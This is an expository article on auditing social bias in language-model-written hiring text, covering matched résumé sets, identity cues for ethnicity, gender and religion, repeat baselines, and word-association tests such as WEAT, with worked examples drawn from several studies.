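# Measuring Social Bias in Long Generated Text Used for Screening and Evaluation

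## Bias in generated screening text and what counts as evidence of it

Screening text is a passage that a language model writes about a person and that informs a decision about them. Common kinds are résumé summaries, hiring rationales and reference letters. Roughly, such text is socially biased if it treats people differently according to the religious, ethnic or other group they seem to belong to. Researchers test for this bias much as economists test for discrimination by employers, by submitting the same application under different names and comparing the results.

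*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on several models, including Llama, an open model from Meta. The researchers gave Llama the same résumé for a chief executive's job under different names. Each time, they asked for three factual sentences and a fourth on how the applicant suited the job. Under a name typical of Asian women, the fourth sentence mentioned "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board" and communicate with stakeholders. Under a name typical of Black men, it listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", which describes what the applicant has been in charge of rather than what the applicant could do. The researchers scored both sentences with a classifier for agency, meaning language that presents a person as active and taking initiative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sentence scored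 0.08 under the Asian woman's name and 0.90 under the Black man's name.

Both summaries describe the same résumé, and across the whole study the factual sentences changed little from name to name. But this pair is limited evidence of bias. The researchers picked it from nearly a million summaries to illustrate a large gap, and a hurried recruiter might not notice the difference the classifier found. A single pair also can't establish that the name caused the difference, because a model may word its verdict differently on two runs with the same name.

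### Kinds of screening text and their readers

A résumé summary condenses an application for a recruiter, who may read it before the full application or instead of it. In some hiring systems, another model uses the summary to rank the applicants. A rationale explains a recommendation to whoever approves the shortlist. An interview report turns notes or a transcript into an assessment, often for panel members who did not attend the interview. Reference letters go out under a human referee's name to employers and admissions committees. Teacher evaluations and performance reviews reach heads of department and promotion committees. Huang (2024), in *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, searched OpenAI's store of customised chatbots for "performance review" and stopped counting after finding more than thirty.

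What an investigator can prove depends on how much the input constrains the text. A reader can check each statement in a résumé summary against the résumé. Huang's prompts to GPT-4 supplied only a name (Mary Woods or John Woods), a gender and a subject, so the model had to invent everything else about the teacher. Reference letters can fall anywhere in between. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), an early study of model-written letters, found that models relied on gender stereotypes when the prompt gave them too little information, and that the invented details made the bias worse.

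### Harm in portrayal and harm in allocation

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when text portrays a group in a way that stereotypes it, demeans it or leaves out its experience. Allocational harm is the unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, which in hiring are interviews, jobs and pay.

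Huang's teacher evaluations are an example of bias in how people are portrayed, and they did not affect anyone's employment. Across six subjects, GPT-4 used words about approachability and support more often when the teacher was a woman, and words about entertainment more often when the teacher was a man. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) compared biographies, professor reviews and reference letters written by humans with those generated by models. Both humans and models described men in more agentic language than women, and in the reviews and letters the gap was much wider in the models' text.

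Differences in portrayal become differences in allocation when someone chooses between people based on how they are described. A recruiter who is hiring a department head and has read only the summaries has reason to prefer the applicant whose summary describes leadership. The evidence for this link is suggestive, but weaker than the argument for it. When Nghiem and colleagues had judge models (language models that score text) rate applicants on the fourth sentence alone, wider gaps in agency went with wider gaps in the rating for fit. However, differences in wording accounted for only 9 to 17 per cent of the variation in the rating gaps. For human readers, *BiasLab* (2026), a framework for measuring model bias on workplace questions, cites an experiment with a racially biased AI adviser. People who saw its recommendations chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, while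 people without it chose across groups at equal rates. But a recommendation is a much stronger influence than a slightly less warm adjective, so the effect of such wording on human readers needs to be tested separately.

The two harms also need to be measured separately because they can diverge for the same candidates. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a rationale for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by roughly 1 to 3 per cent. The models recommended management jobs only slightly more for men. The rationales used more words of warmth and fewer of agency for women, but largely because the researchers had put such words into the women's résumés. An investigator who saw only the rationales could mistake wording carried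 over from the résumés for the model's own stereotype, and would miss the salary gap.

### Why a passage is harder to score than an answer

When a model must answer "hire" or "reject", an investigator can count the answers, but a four-sentence summary has no comparable unit to count. Gallegos and colleagues call bias local when it appears in the choice of a word in its context, and global when it is a property of a whole span of text. Screening text can contain either kind, in at least four places.

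- **Emphasis.** A summary may spend two sentences on a candidate's committee work and half a clause on the budget she managed.
- **Omission.** It may leave the budget out.
- **Hedging.** "Led the migration" and "appears to have helped lead the migration" rest on the same line of a résumé. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), a study of targeted messages, measures this by counting words such as "might" against words such as "will".
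- **Order.** A career gap in the opening sentence colours what follows more than the same gap at the end.

Generated text can be biased without containing a hostile word. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes portraits that seem positive but are still limiting, such as when some groups are written about in an inspirational or patronising tone while others are called "professional" and "precise". A program that counts positive and negative words would flag neither kind of description.

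Omission is especially hard to detect because the passage itself contains no trace of it. *MABPD* (2026), which presents a system for detecting bias in news articles, classifies 100 biased articles that the system missed. In 46 of them, the bias lay in what the article left out. Omissions are harder to detect in news than in hiring, since nobody has a complete list of what a reporter could have included. An auditor can compare a résumé summary with the résumé itself, and with the summary that the model wrote for the same résumé under another name.

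Most of a passage carries no bias, so averaging a score over the whole passage can hide the bias in the rest. If one sentence in four shifts by 0.4 on some scale and the others don't change, the passage's average moves by only 0.1. Nghiem and colleagues found that average sentiment differed between name groups by no more than about 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the closing sentences of the same summaries sometimes differed sharply. It therefore makes sense to score the evaluative framing, the wording that judges the candidate, separately from the reported facts.

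Short tests are not a reliable substitute for measuring bias in long text. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three brief tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with three longer writing tasks: bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises. Across seven models, using the brief tests to identify the model with the least biased writing worked no better than chance. Results on the writing tasks were also largely unrelated to one another, so there is little reason to expect a model that scores well on stories to score well on reference letters.

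### Bias relative to a standard

So far "bias" has meant an unexplained difference between groups. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, define it more exactly. They observe how strongly a text associates a concept, such as "scientist" or "initiative", with each of a set of social groups, then compare those associations with a reference standard, which is what the associations would be if there were no bias. Social bias is the divergence between the two, and their DivDist framework expresses it as a number. They criticize most measures in the field for leaving the standard unstated, as if bias were an absolute quantity like weight.

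Whether a text counts as biased can depend on the standard used to judge it. In the longer 2022 version of their paper, Bommasani and Liang (2022) score occupations in English Wikipedia from −0.5 (linked only with men) to +0.5 (linked only with women). Their automatic count puts "nurse" at +0.097, or about 60 per cent female. A model that writes about 60 female nurses for every 40 male nurses would therefore be unbiased by the standard of Wikipedia, but biased towards women by a standard of equal representation.

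| Reference standard | Expected share of women | Verdict on a 60 per cent share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of the groups | 50% | Leans towards women by 10 points |
| Labour statistics (taking nine nurses in ten as women, a round figure for the United States) | 90% | Leans towards men by 30 points |
| Training data (taking Wikipedia as the whole of it) | 60% | No bias |

Each row gives a reasonable standard for comparison. Comparing the text with labour statistics shows whether it exaggerates or understates the existing division of work. Comparing it with the training data shows what the model has added. Bommasani and Liang compared text generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with its training data and found the generated text marginally less gender-biased. This means that training did not make the bias worse, but it doesn't establish whether the generated text is acceptable.

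For screening text about an individual, equal treatment is usually the right standard. The investigator can hold the record constant by using a matched set of versions of one candidate file that differ only in identity cues, such as a name, pronoun, language, membership or stated religion. When the record is the same, the share of women among nurses is no reason to describe a male nurse differently from a female one. Gallegos and colleagues call this requirement invariance, meaning that the output should stay the same, by some chosen measure, when one group replaces another in the input. The choice of measure matters because two summaries of the same person are seldom identical word for word.

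### Directional bias and symmetric instability

Suppose four candidates each apply under name A and under name B, and a judge model marks the resulting summaries out of ten. If the summary under A scores a point higher for all four, the bias is directional, lowering each candidate's mark by one point under B. If A scores a point higher for two candidates and a point lower for the other two, the average difference is zero, yet every candidate's mark changed with the name. Nghiem and colleagues call this second pattern symmetric instability and found something close to it in one of their tests. The average marks of eight name groups were within 0.04 points of each other, but for 14 per cent of candidates the highest and lowest marks across the eight names were at least two points apart.

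Whether or not this counts as social bias, Nghiem and colleagues argue that it is a harm that ordinary fairness audits miss. It violates counterfactual fairness, the principle that a decision about a person should not change if only the person's group changes. An applicant rejected because of her name is still harmed if the same name helped someone else. They also draw on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that systematic exclusion on arbitrary grounds wrongs people even if it doesn't affect one group more than another.

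By contrast, Bommasani and Liang's definition follows a social science usage that treats bias as a "systematic asymmetry" and concerns broad groups, not particular individuals. If a model's summaries credit every group with initiative equally often, the observed associations do not diverge from the equal-treatment standard. Fairness research had already made a similar distinction between group fairness, which requires similar statistics for each group, and individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people.

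One finding by Nghiem and colleagues strengthens the sceptics' case. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where changing the name produced an extreme shift in wording, a second run under the same name had also produced one. Much of the instability therefore comes from files that the model describes erratically whatever the name, which is a fault in a hiring tool but hardly a racial bias. However, in the three open models, large shifts were still more frequent between names than between repeat runs, and pairs involving Hispanic and Asian names recurred near the top of the list. If the descriptions of one group's members vary more than those of others, that group is worse off in a way that an average doesn't show, and this would be an asymmetry even on the stricter definition.

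The dispute is partly about what the word "bias" means, and an audit can avoid most of it by reporting two figures: the average difference between groups, and the typical size of the change in output when only the name changes. The second figure is evidence of an effect of identity only to the extent that it exceeds the repeat baseline, which is the variation between two outputs for the same input.

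### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Several methods of measuring association compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or passage, chosen so that texts with similar uses lie close together. Older systems stored one fixed embedding per word, while current language models compute a new one for each occurrence, depending on the words around it. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the principle because they can be plotted as a point on paper.

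Each point can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. In an invented example, "decisive" is at (3, 4), "Ryan" at (4, 3) and "Emily" at (5, 0), so each arrow has length 5.

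- "Decisive" and "Ryan": (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.96
- "Decisive" and "Emily": (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) ÷ 25 = 0.60

In this toy space, "decisive" is closer to "Ryan" by 0.36. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) combines many such differences across lists of words for each group and attribute.

The same arithmetic works on whole passages, but averaging can hide a difference in a single sentence. Suppose a passage's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, and two summaries share three factual sentences, each at (5, 0). The last sentence is at (5, 0) in one summary and (0, 5) in the other. These two sentences are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. The passages average (5, 0) and (3.75, 1.25), and their similarity is about 0.95. An investigator who compared only the passages would conclude that the name made almost no difference.

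### The order of work

1. Fix the kind of text, its reader and the decision it feeds. Choose the groups and write down the reference standard before generating anything, since a standard chosen afterwards can produce whichever verdict suits.
2. Build the matched sets. Any wording that differs between versions besides the identity cue may reappear in the output and pass for bias.
3. Generate each version more than once, to obtain the repeat baseline.
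4. Score the passages with word counts, classifiers, embeddings, human raters or a judge model, keeping evaluative framing apart from facts.
5. Compare versions of the same candidate, and set the differences against the repeat baseline. Dividing a group difference by the spread of the scores gives an effect size, which allows comparison between tests on different scales.
6. Check the score's validity, the degree to which it reflects the thing it is meant to measure. A classifier's gap of 0.82 in agency is of little use if readers of the two passages see no difference in initiative.
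7. Connect the text to selection. Auditors commonly use the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group: if 30 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another reach the interview, the ratio is 0.75.

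## Building matched candidates and prompts

A matched set holds a candidate's file constant and changes only the identity cue. If a model consistently describes the versions differently across many files, the cue is responsible. Most of the work in building a matched set is finding out what else the cue conveys, because readers infer class as well as ethnicity from a name, and a club membership may be a real qualification.

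### Fixing the professional record

Researchers start with base résumés that have no names, which they take from a public collection or write themselves. Keita and colleagues used a public dataset of anonymised résumés in 24 occupational categories. Nearly all of these résumés gave employers as "Company Name", so an employer's prestige could not act as a cue. The team also deleted the words "exotic" and "primitive" from six résumés because a model might interpret them as ethnic descriptions. Models may have been trained on public résumés, but every version of a candidate shares the same text, so anything a model has memorised from it is common to all the versions being compared.

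Writing the résumés gives more control. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had a model write one résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore. They told it to give each candidate slightly less experience than required and leave out one secondary skill. A flawless candidate would already score 100, so the cue could only lower the score.

Once the versions exist, a program should compare them and reject any difference outside the inserted cues. The fixed record should also include the applicant's age. First names go in and out of fashion, so "Dorothy" suggests an older applicant than "Madison" unless the file indicates age. Keita and colleagues assigned each résumé one age band and used it in every version of that résumé.

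### Choosing groups and a comparison version

The groups should be ones that the tool will evaluate and that matter legally or to the employer. Keita and colleagues took five groups from US federal statistical categories and added Arab applicants. Studies of language models seldom include Arab applicants, although field experiments have found discrimination against them.

A neutral version of each résumé helps to show whether a gap between groups is an advantage for one or a penalty for another. *HALF* (2025), a fairness test for language models, makes the neutral version by removing names, pronouns and ethnic references. It then makes six more versions by adding a short phrase at the start, such as "Arab female software engineer". If the cue to group identity is an activity or a membership, the neutral version needs a bland activity in the same place. Without one, the neutral résumé is shorter,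 and a model may prefer the other version because it is fuller.

### What names convey besides ethnicity

Names are the usual cue because every application has one. For *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) collected more than 44,170 ratings of 600 full names from 4,026 people in the United States. Respondents judged people with Hispanic names about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens than people with White names. They also assumed that people with Hispanic and Black names had less education and lower incomes. If a model's summary is less enthusiastic for a Hispanic name, the difference may therefore reflect presumed immigration status or class. To isolate ethnicity, an investigator can use these ratings to pick names that differ in perceived race but are close on perceived income, education and citizenship.

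The right choice of names depends on the question. Names matched on class are right for explaining a gap between groups. Typical names are better for estimating how large the gap will be in use, because real applicants' names carry class and other associations together, and an employer's tool will respond to all of them.

In European studies, a name may signal that an applicant is foreign without signalling a specific origin. Martiniello and Verhaeghe (2022), in *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?*, had 990 Belgians rate 180 names. Respondents recognised Moroccan names as non-Belgian 98.9 per cent of the time, but identified them as Moroccan only 34.0 per cent of the time. They identified Congolese names as Congolese only 11.4 per cent of the time. A study that reports different treatment of "Moroccan" and "Congolese" applicants using only names may therefore be comparing two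 sets of names that readers see as equally foreign. Models may identify origins better than Belgian respondents, but that needs checking for each model.

Other cues have their own side effects:

| Cue | What else it may convey | How to limit the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Class, education, citizenship, age, religion | Choose names with similar ratings; state age and work permission |
| Honorific | Marital status, in the case of "Mrs." | Use "Ms." for all women |
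| Membership | Leadership, professional contacts, a relevant skill | Give every version the same role in a similar body |
| Language | A useful skill, or recent migration | Leave out jobs where it would help; list equal numbers of languages |
| Stated identity | An unusual decision to disclose it | Run a subtler cue as well |

Crabtree and colleagues warn that explicit statements, though they look cleaner than names, may combine even more signals or draw a very different response. Testing both is safer. *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026) tested hiring decisions with explicit descriptions of applicants and with first names, and found some bias in all four models examined.

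### Signalling religion

Religion is harder to isolate than ethnicity because the two overlap heavily. Martiniello and Verhaeghe found that people read religiosity from names, along with gender, class and education. *Different names, different discrimination?*, a study of rental applications that included Moroccan and Polish names, treats distaste for religiosity as a separate possible cause of the discrimination it measures. If a model describes applicants with Moroccan names less warmly, we can't tell from the name alone whether the model is responding to their origin or their presumed faith.

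Adding a religious activity to a candidate's application may not isolate the effect of religion. In *Can immigrants counteract employer discrimination?*, a field experiment, half of the applicants born in Somalia and Iraq mentioned being active in a local mosque. Employers did not treat them worse than the other half. But most migrants from those countries are Muslim, and employers had probably already assumed that these applicants were too. The experiment can therefore test whether practising a religion counts against these applicants, but not whether being Muslim does. The researchers acknowledge that their design does not separate religion from ethnicity or country of birth. In *Job Type, Religion, and Muslim Gender as Predictors of Discrimination*, the raters may also have reacted to ethnicity or immigration status, even though the materials specified that the candidates lived and had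 been to school in Canada.

Language is an even weaker cue for religion. Many Arabic speakers are Christian, and most Muslims are not native speakers of Arabic, so a line reading "fluent in Arabic" mainly conveys ethnicity.

A stated affiliation is useful because an investigator can attach it to any name. *Religious affiliation seldom seems to influence hiring or competence ratings* used this approach with people in Sweden and the United States, who rated atheist, Christian and Muslim applicants. Few résumés state a religion outright, so a membership is more natural, and it can still name the faith. The role should stay the same across versions, such as treasurer of a Muslim association in one and treasurer of a Christian association in another.

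Studies of ethnicity can also vary religion by accident. In Tan and colleagues' cue lists, three of the ten Malay profiles mention work at a mosque and three of the ten Indian profiles mention a temple, while none of the Chinese or Caucasian profiles mentions a place of worship. A lower score for the Malay versions could come from ethnicity, from religion or from the mention of any religious activity.

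### Randomising names and holding the prompt constant

If a study uses one name to represent a whole group, its result may reflect that name rather than the group. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built four pairs of candidates for each of 6,007 job postings and drew the names at random from published lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each combination of group and gender, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés.

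The prompt, model version and settings must stay the same for every version of a candidate. Burema and colleagues found that all their models were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Even a seemingly administrative change can outweigh the effect under study. In one part of their experiment, Keita and colleagues generated Llama's answers for the Native American and White versions in a second run. The median salary estimate in that run was $66,200, against $108,000 for the other four groups. The researchers traced the difference to the run and flagged it. Anyone who had overlooked the change would have reported a racial pay gap of nearly 40 per cent. Researchers can prevent this by generating all versions of a candidate in one run, in random order, and logging the exact model used.

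Telling a model to disregard information is no substitute for removing it. When Keita and colleagues told models to estimate a salary "based on the name only" but still supplied the full résumé, the gap between the estimates for men and women widened in eight of ten cases.

Finally, each version needs several outputs to supply the repeat baseline. Male and female versions of a résumé in the same study received job lists with few titles in common, but in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two lists generated from the same prompt had no more titles in common than that. Some studies reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. An audit of a tool should use the tool's own temperature.

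### A matched set with twelve versions

The study by Keita and colleagues combines these choices and changes several cues together. They made twelve versions of each of the 2,484 résumés, with a man and a woman from each of six groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American), for a total of 29,808 applications. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama and Mistral) evaluated each application in two roles. One was a regular recruiter working under time pressure without training in bias, and the other was a senior HR expert with training in fairness. In each role, a model answered five requests, three for a salary, one for a list of jobs and one for a short rationale. The design therefore called for 29,808 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 1,490,400 requests. All five models are now old, so the design will stay useful longer than the results.

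Four kinds of cue changed between versions:

- a name with an honorific, such as "Mrs. Emily Walker" or "Mr. Ryan Allen";
- pronouns;
- a clause about memberships and, for some groups, a language;
- descriptive wording, with "empathetic" or "supportive" for women and "decisive" or "strong" for men.

When instructed to consider the entire profile, the models favoured the male versions on salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The role had little consistent effect on the gap. But the male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names, so either could have caused the gap.

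To separate the effect of the identity header (name, honorific and pronouns) from that of the description, the researchers took 300 of the résumés in White and Black versions and mixed the gender cues. Some versions paired a man's header with the female-coded description, and others paired a woman's header with the male-coded description. The two effects add up to the original gap. The table shows them as a percentage of salary for four models in the role of regular recruiter.

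| Model | Male header instead of female | Male-coded description instead of female-coded | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

In three of the four models, a header with a man's name, honorific and pronouns raised the salary when the description stayed the same. In the senior HR expert role, this happened only with Llama. The male-coded description raised the salary in every model and both roles. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap.

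The effect of the description is hard to attribute entirely to bias. The phrases for men included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", while those for women included "people manager" and "team lead", and a recruiter might reasonably expect to pay a board committee chair more. The header effect is better evidence of gender bias, because a name and a pronoun should not affect pay.

In the rationales, by contrast, swapping the header while keeping the description detectably changed the use of warmth or agency adjectives in only one of 16 tests, where the man's header led to less agentic wording. So the warmer wording for women in the main study mostly repeated wording from the résumés.

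To check for such repetition, Keita and colleagues deleted the same words from both rationales of a pair. Deleting only the words of each rationale's own résumé can create a gap even if the model treats both candidates alike. For example, if "strong" appeared only in the male résumés, it would disappear from the men's rationales and stay in the women's. For the regular recruiter, the deletion reduced the gap in warmth from 1.03–2.28 percentage points, depending on the model, to 0–1.26, and the gap in agency from 0.85–2.09 points to 0.01–0.53. DeepSeek kept 70 per cent of its gap in warmth, so at least one model introduced a difference that it did not copy from the résumés.

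An audit of generated text should leave gendered adjectives out of the input or cross them with the names, as this experiment did. Otherwise, the score largely measures how faithfully the model copies those adjectives.

### Checking that models recognise the groups

A cue can test how a model treats a group only if the model recognises the cue. Keita and colleagues showed four of their models 504 applications and asked for each candidate's gender and ethnic group, with "cannot tell" as an option. They then repeated the questions with only the honorific and name.

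| Intended group | Identified from full profile | Identified from honorific and name |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Asian | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| Black | 98.5% | 45.8% |
| Hispanic | 99.7% | 83.9% |
| Native American | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| White | 7.7% | 30.4% |

The models answered "cannot tell" for most White profiles. The clause for White applicants mentioned an alumni network and local volunteering, which could describe anyone. Comparing the Black and White versions in this study is therefore closer to comparing a candidate whose group is obvious with one whose group is unstated. The White and Native American versions also had the lowest average salary ranks. The models failed to identify these two groups most often, so the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a profile identifies the applicant as a member of a minority group.

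Many studies use names as their only cue. Models recognised Black names less than half the time, so a null result from those names could mean that the model treated the groups equally or that it missed the cue. The check is limited because a model may respond to a cue without being able to name the group when asked. It also covers only models, so if people will read the summaries alongside the résumés, human raters should answer the same questions.

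### What anonymised résumés still reveal

Some employers remove names, gender and nationality before screening candidates. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a model could still infer a candidate's group from the remaining information, and whether this affected its judgement.

Tan and colleagues added four lines to their 100 Singaporean résumés, giving languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five profiles for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women). With one unmarked version per job, this made 4,100 files. The 18 models inferred ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997, and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. F1 falls with both missed and mistaken identifications, and a perfect score is 1.

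The researchers then removed the lines one at a time and asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to guess again. With only the languages left, its score for ethnicity was still about 0.97. Its score for gender depended on the other lines, rising from 0.474 with languages alone to 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. Thirty-two human volunteers did about as well once they had seen all four lines.

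The languages listed on a résumé are therefore enough to reveal ethnicity. The experiment doesn't show that they are necessary, because the researchers always removed them last, after every other cue. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether other cues are enough. All 620 of its Australian résumés listed English as the only language, and the text was identical up to a final section on community work, activities and interests. Chen and Xiao wrote that section for five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese) at three levels of obviousness. Nine open models identified the intended background 75.7 per cent of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the subtlest cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 per cent. A test that used only explicit cues would have missed that difference between models.

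An employer can delete a languages field automatically. Community work is harder to remove because a sentence that reveals a candidate's background may also describe relevant experience.

A model can infer an applicant's group without treating that group differently, and in one study the format of the question produced false signs of bias. Chen and Xiao had models choose between a résumé with its final section and the same résumé without it. When they forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. The models also tended to prefer the résumé with the final section. It won 64.8 per cent of comparisons when that section had no group cues, more than with any section that had them (58.8 to 63.4 per cent). Under this forced choice, one comparison with Anglo applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed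 ties, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94 per cent of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

A tie option can hide a weak preference, so ties alone do not rule one out. But the models also scored each résumé separately, and any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

Tan and colleagues avoided two of these faults by allowing ties and showing each pair in both orders. They still found that models tended to favour the Chinese and Caucasian versions. However, their unmarked résumé had no section on languages and interests, which inflates every group's win rate against it. In a follow-up where the only addition was a line of languages, GPT-5-mini gave the Chinese versions a win rate of 0.89, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The least favoured language group reached about 0.76. Most of the excess over 0.5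 is therefore a preference for having the line. Only the difference of 0.13 between the groups is evidence about ethnicity, and in another model that difference was 0.008.

Some of that difference may be a judgement about skill. The job advertisements did not require Mandarin, but about three quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, and an employer there might well value Mandarin. This could also explain why Chen and Xiao, who held language constant, found almost no effect on scores. But the two studies used different models, countries and job descriptions, so this explanation is a guess.

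### A worked design for a religion test

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a model's résumé summaries treat Muslim and Christian applicants differently. The main problem is varying religion without also varying ethnicity, which the employer can solve by creating candidates with every combination of the two.

Each résumé has six versions, each pairing one of two names, one Arab and one White American, with one of three volunteer roles: treasurer of a Muslim community association, a Christian community association, or a neighbourhood association. Each name appears with all three roles, so a difference between roles can't come from the name. The Arab names should be ones that both Muslims and Christians use, such as Nadia or Karim, and not Mohammed. Half the résumés have women's names and half have men's. All versions list English as the only language.

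**Number of résumés.** The number of résumés a study needs depends on the effect size *d*, which is the average difference between two versions of the same candidate divided by the spread of those differences. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 7.84 ÷ *d*² résumés. For an effect of 0.2 that is 196, so 200 is enough. The salary gaps in Keita and colleagues' study had effect sizes from 0.12 to 0.37, and detecting the smallest would take about 545 résumés.

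**Repeats.** Five summaries of each version, from one fixed prompt, give the repeat baseline.

As a second cue, 50 of the résumés replace the association membership with a line reading "Religion: Muslim", "Religion: Christian" or "Religion: none". The volunteer role is the same in every version. This smaller test can detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger, but it shows whether stating a religion and listing a membership have effects in the same direction.

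| Part | Calculation | Summaries per model |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test | 200 résumés × 2 names × 3 roles × 5 repeats | 6,000 |
| Stated-religion test | 50 résumés × 2 names × 3 statements × 5 repeats | 1,500 |
| Total | | 7,500 |

For three models the total is 22,500 summaries.

The main comparison is between the Muslim and Christian associations under the same name. The neighbourhood association may not be a neutral baseline for applicants with Arab names, because a model could treat them as Muslim anyway. For these applicants, a gap between the Muslim and neighbourhood versions would show the effect of making the religion explicit, much as in the field experiment with mosque activity.

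Before the main run, the investigator should show each model 30 files of each version, 180 in all, and ask separately for the candidate's religion and ethnic origin. The models should name the stated religion nearly every time. Their answers about ethnic origin should not change between the Muslim and Christian versions of the same name. If they do, the membership also changes the perceived ethnicity, and the cue needs rewriting.

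## Word-association tests applied to words, sentences and whole passages

Psychologists developed word-association tests to measure attitudes that people may not admit to. Computer scientists adapted them to the embeddings of single words, and later to sentences and passages. The arithmetic hardly changed, but the tests rely on several assumptions that a list of single words can satisfy and a passage about a job applicant does not.

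### From reaction times to cosine similarity

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words using two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and insects with pleasant ones. Most people are slower in this round, and the experimenters take the delay as a measure of how strongly people associate flowers with pleasantness. With 32 participants, the effect size was 1.35, where 0.8 counts as large.

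In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced the reaction times of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with cosine similarity between word embeddings. They used GloVe, a set of fixed embeddings made from 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. They reproduced every IAT result they tried, including the links between European American names and pleasant words and between men's names and careers.

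They also tested names from a hiring experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview offer than those with African American names. In the embeddings, which were trained on web text, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two word lists. This match doesn't show that the association caused the employers' choices.

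### WEAT, step by step

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses four lists of words. Two target sets of equal size, X and Y, usually stand for the groups. Two attribute sets, A and B, stand for the qualities. Each target word *w* gets a score, which is its average cosine similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

s(*w*, A, B) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) over A − mean cos(*w*, *b*) over B

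A positive score means the word is closer to A. In the invented example below, X contains two names common among Christians, and Y contains two names common among Muslims. A contains "honest" and "reliable", and B contains "dishonest" and "unreliable".

| Name | Set | Mean similarity to A | Mean similarity to B | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher | X | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Peter | X | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
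| Fatima | Y | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Mohammed | Y | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores together. The averages are 0.04 and −0.02, so the gap is 0.06. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.034, and *d* is about 1.77. (This uses the population formula for the standard deviation. The sample formula gives 1.53, so a study should state which it used.)

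A permutation test then measures how often chance would produce a gap at least this large. If the grouping of the names made no difference, every way of dividing them into two labelled pairs would be equally likely. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y, here 0.08 − (−0.04) = 0.12. There are six such divisions, and only the real one reaches 0.12. The one-sided *p*-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, so the result is not statistically significant even though the effect size is more than twice the usual threshold for "large".

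With so few names, no result could be statistically significant. The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/20 with three names per group, 1/70 with four and 1/12,870 with eight. The formula that Caliskan and colleagues printed counts only divisions whose test statistic exceeds that of the real division, which would make *p* zero in this example. Counting the real division as well keeps *p* above zero.

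The null hypothesis also sets a reference standard, since a score of zero requires the two groups to be equally close to the attributes. In a second test, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender associations of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. The embeddings therefore look biased if the standard is equal association, but they reflect labour statistics fairly accurately.

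### What the effect size leaves out

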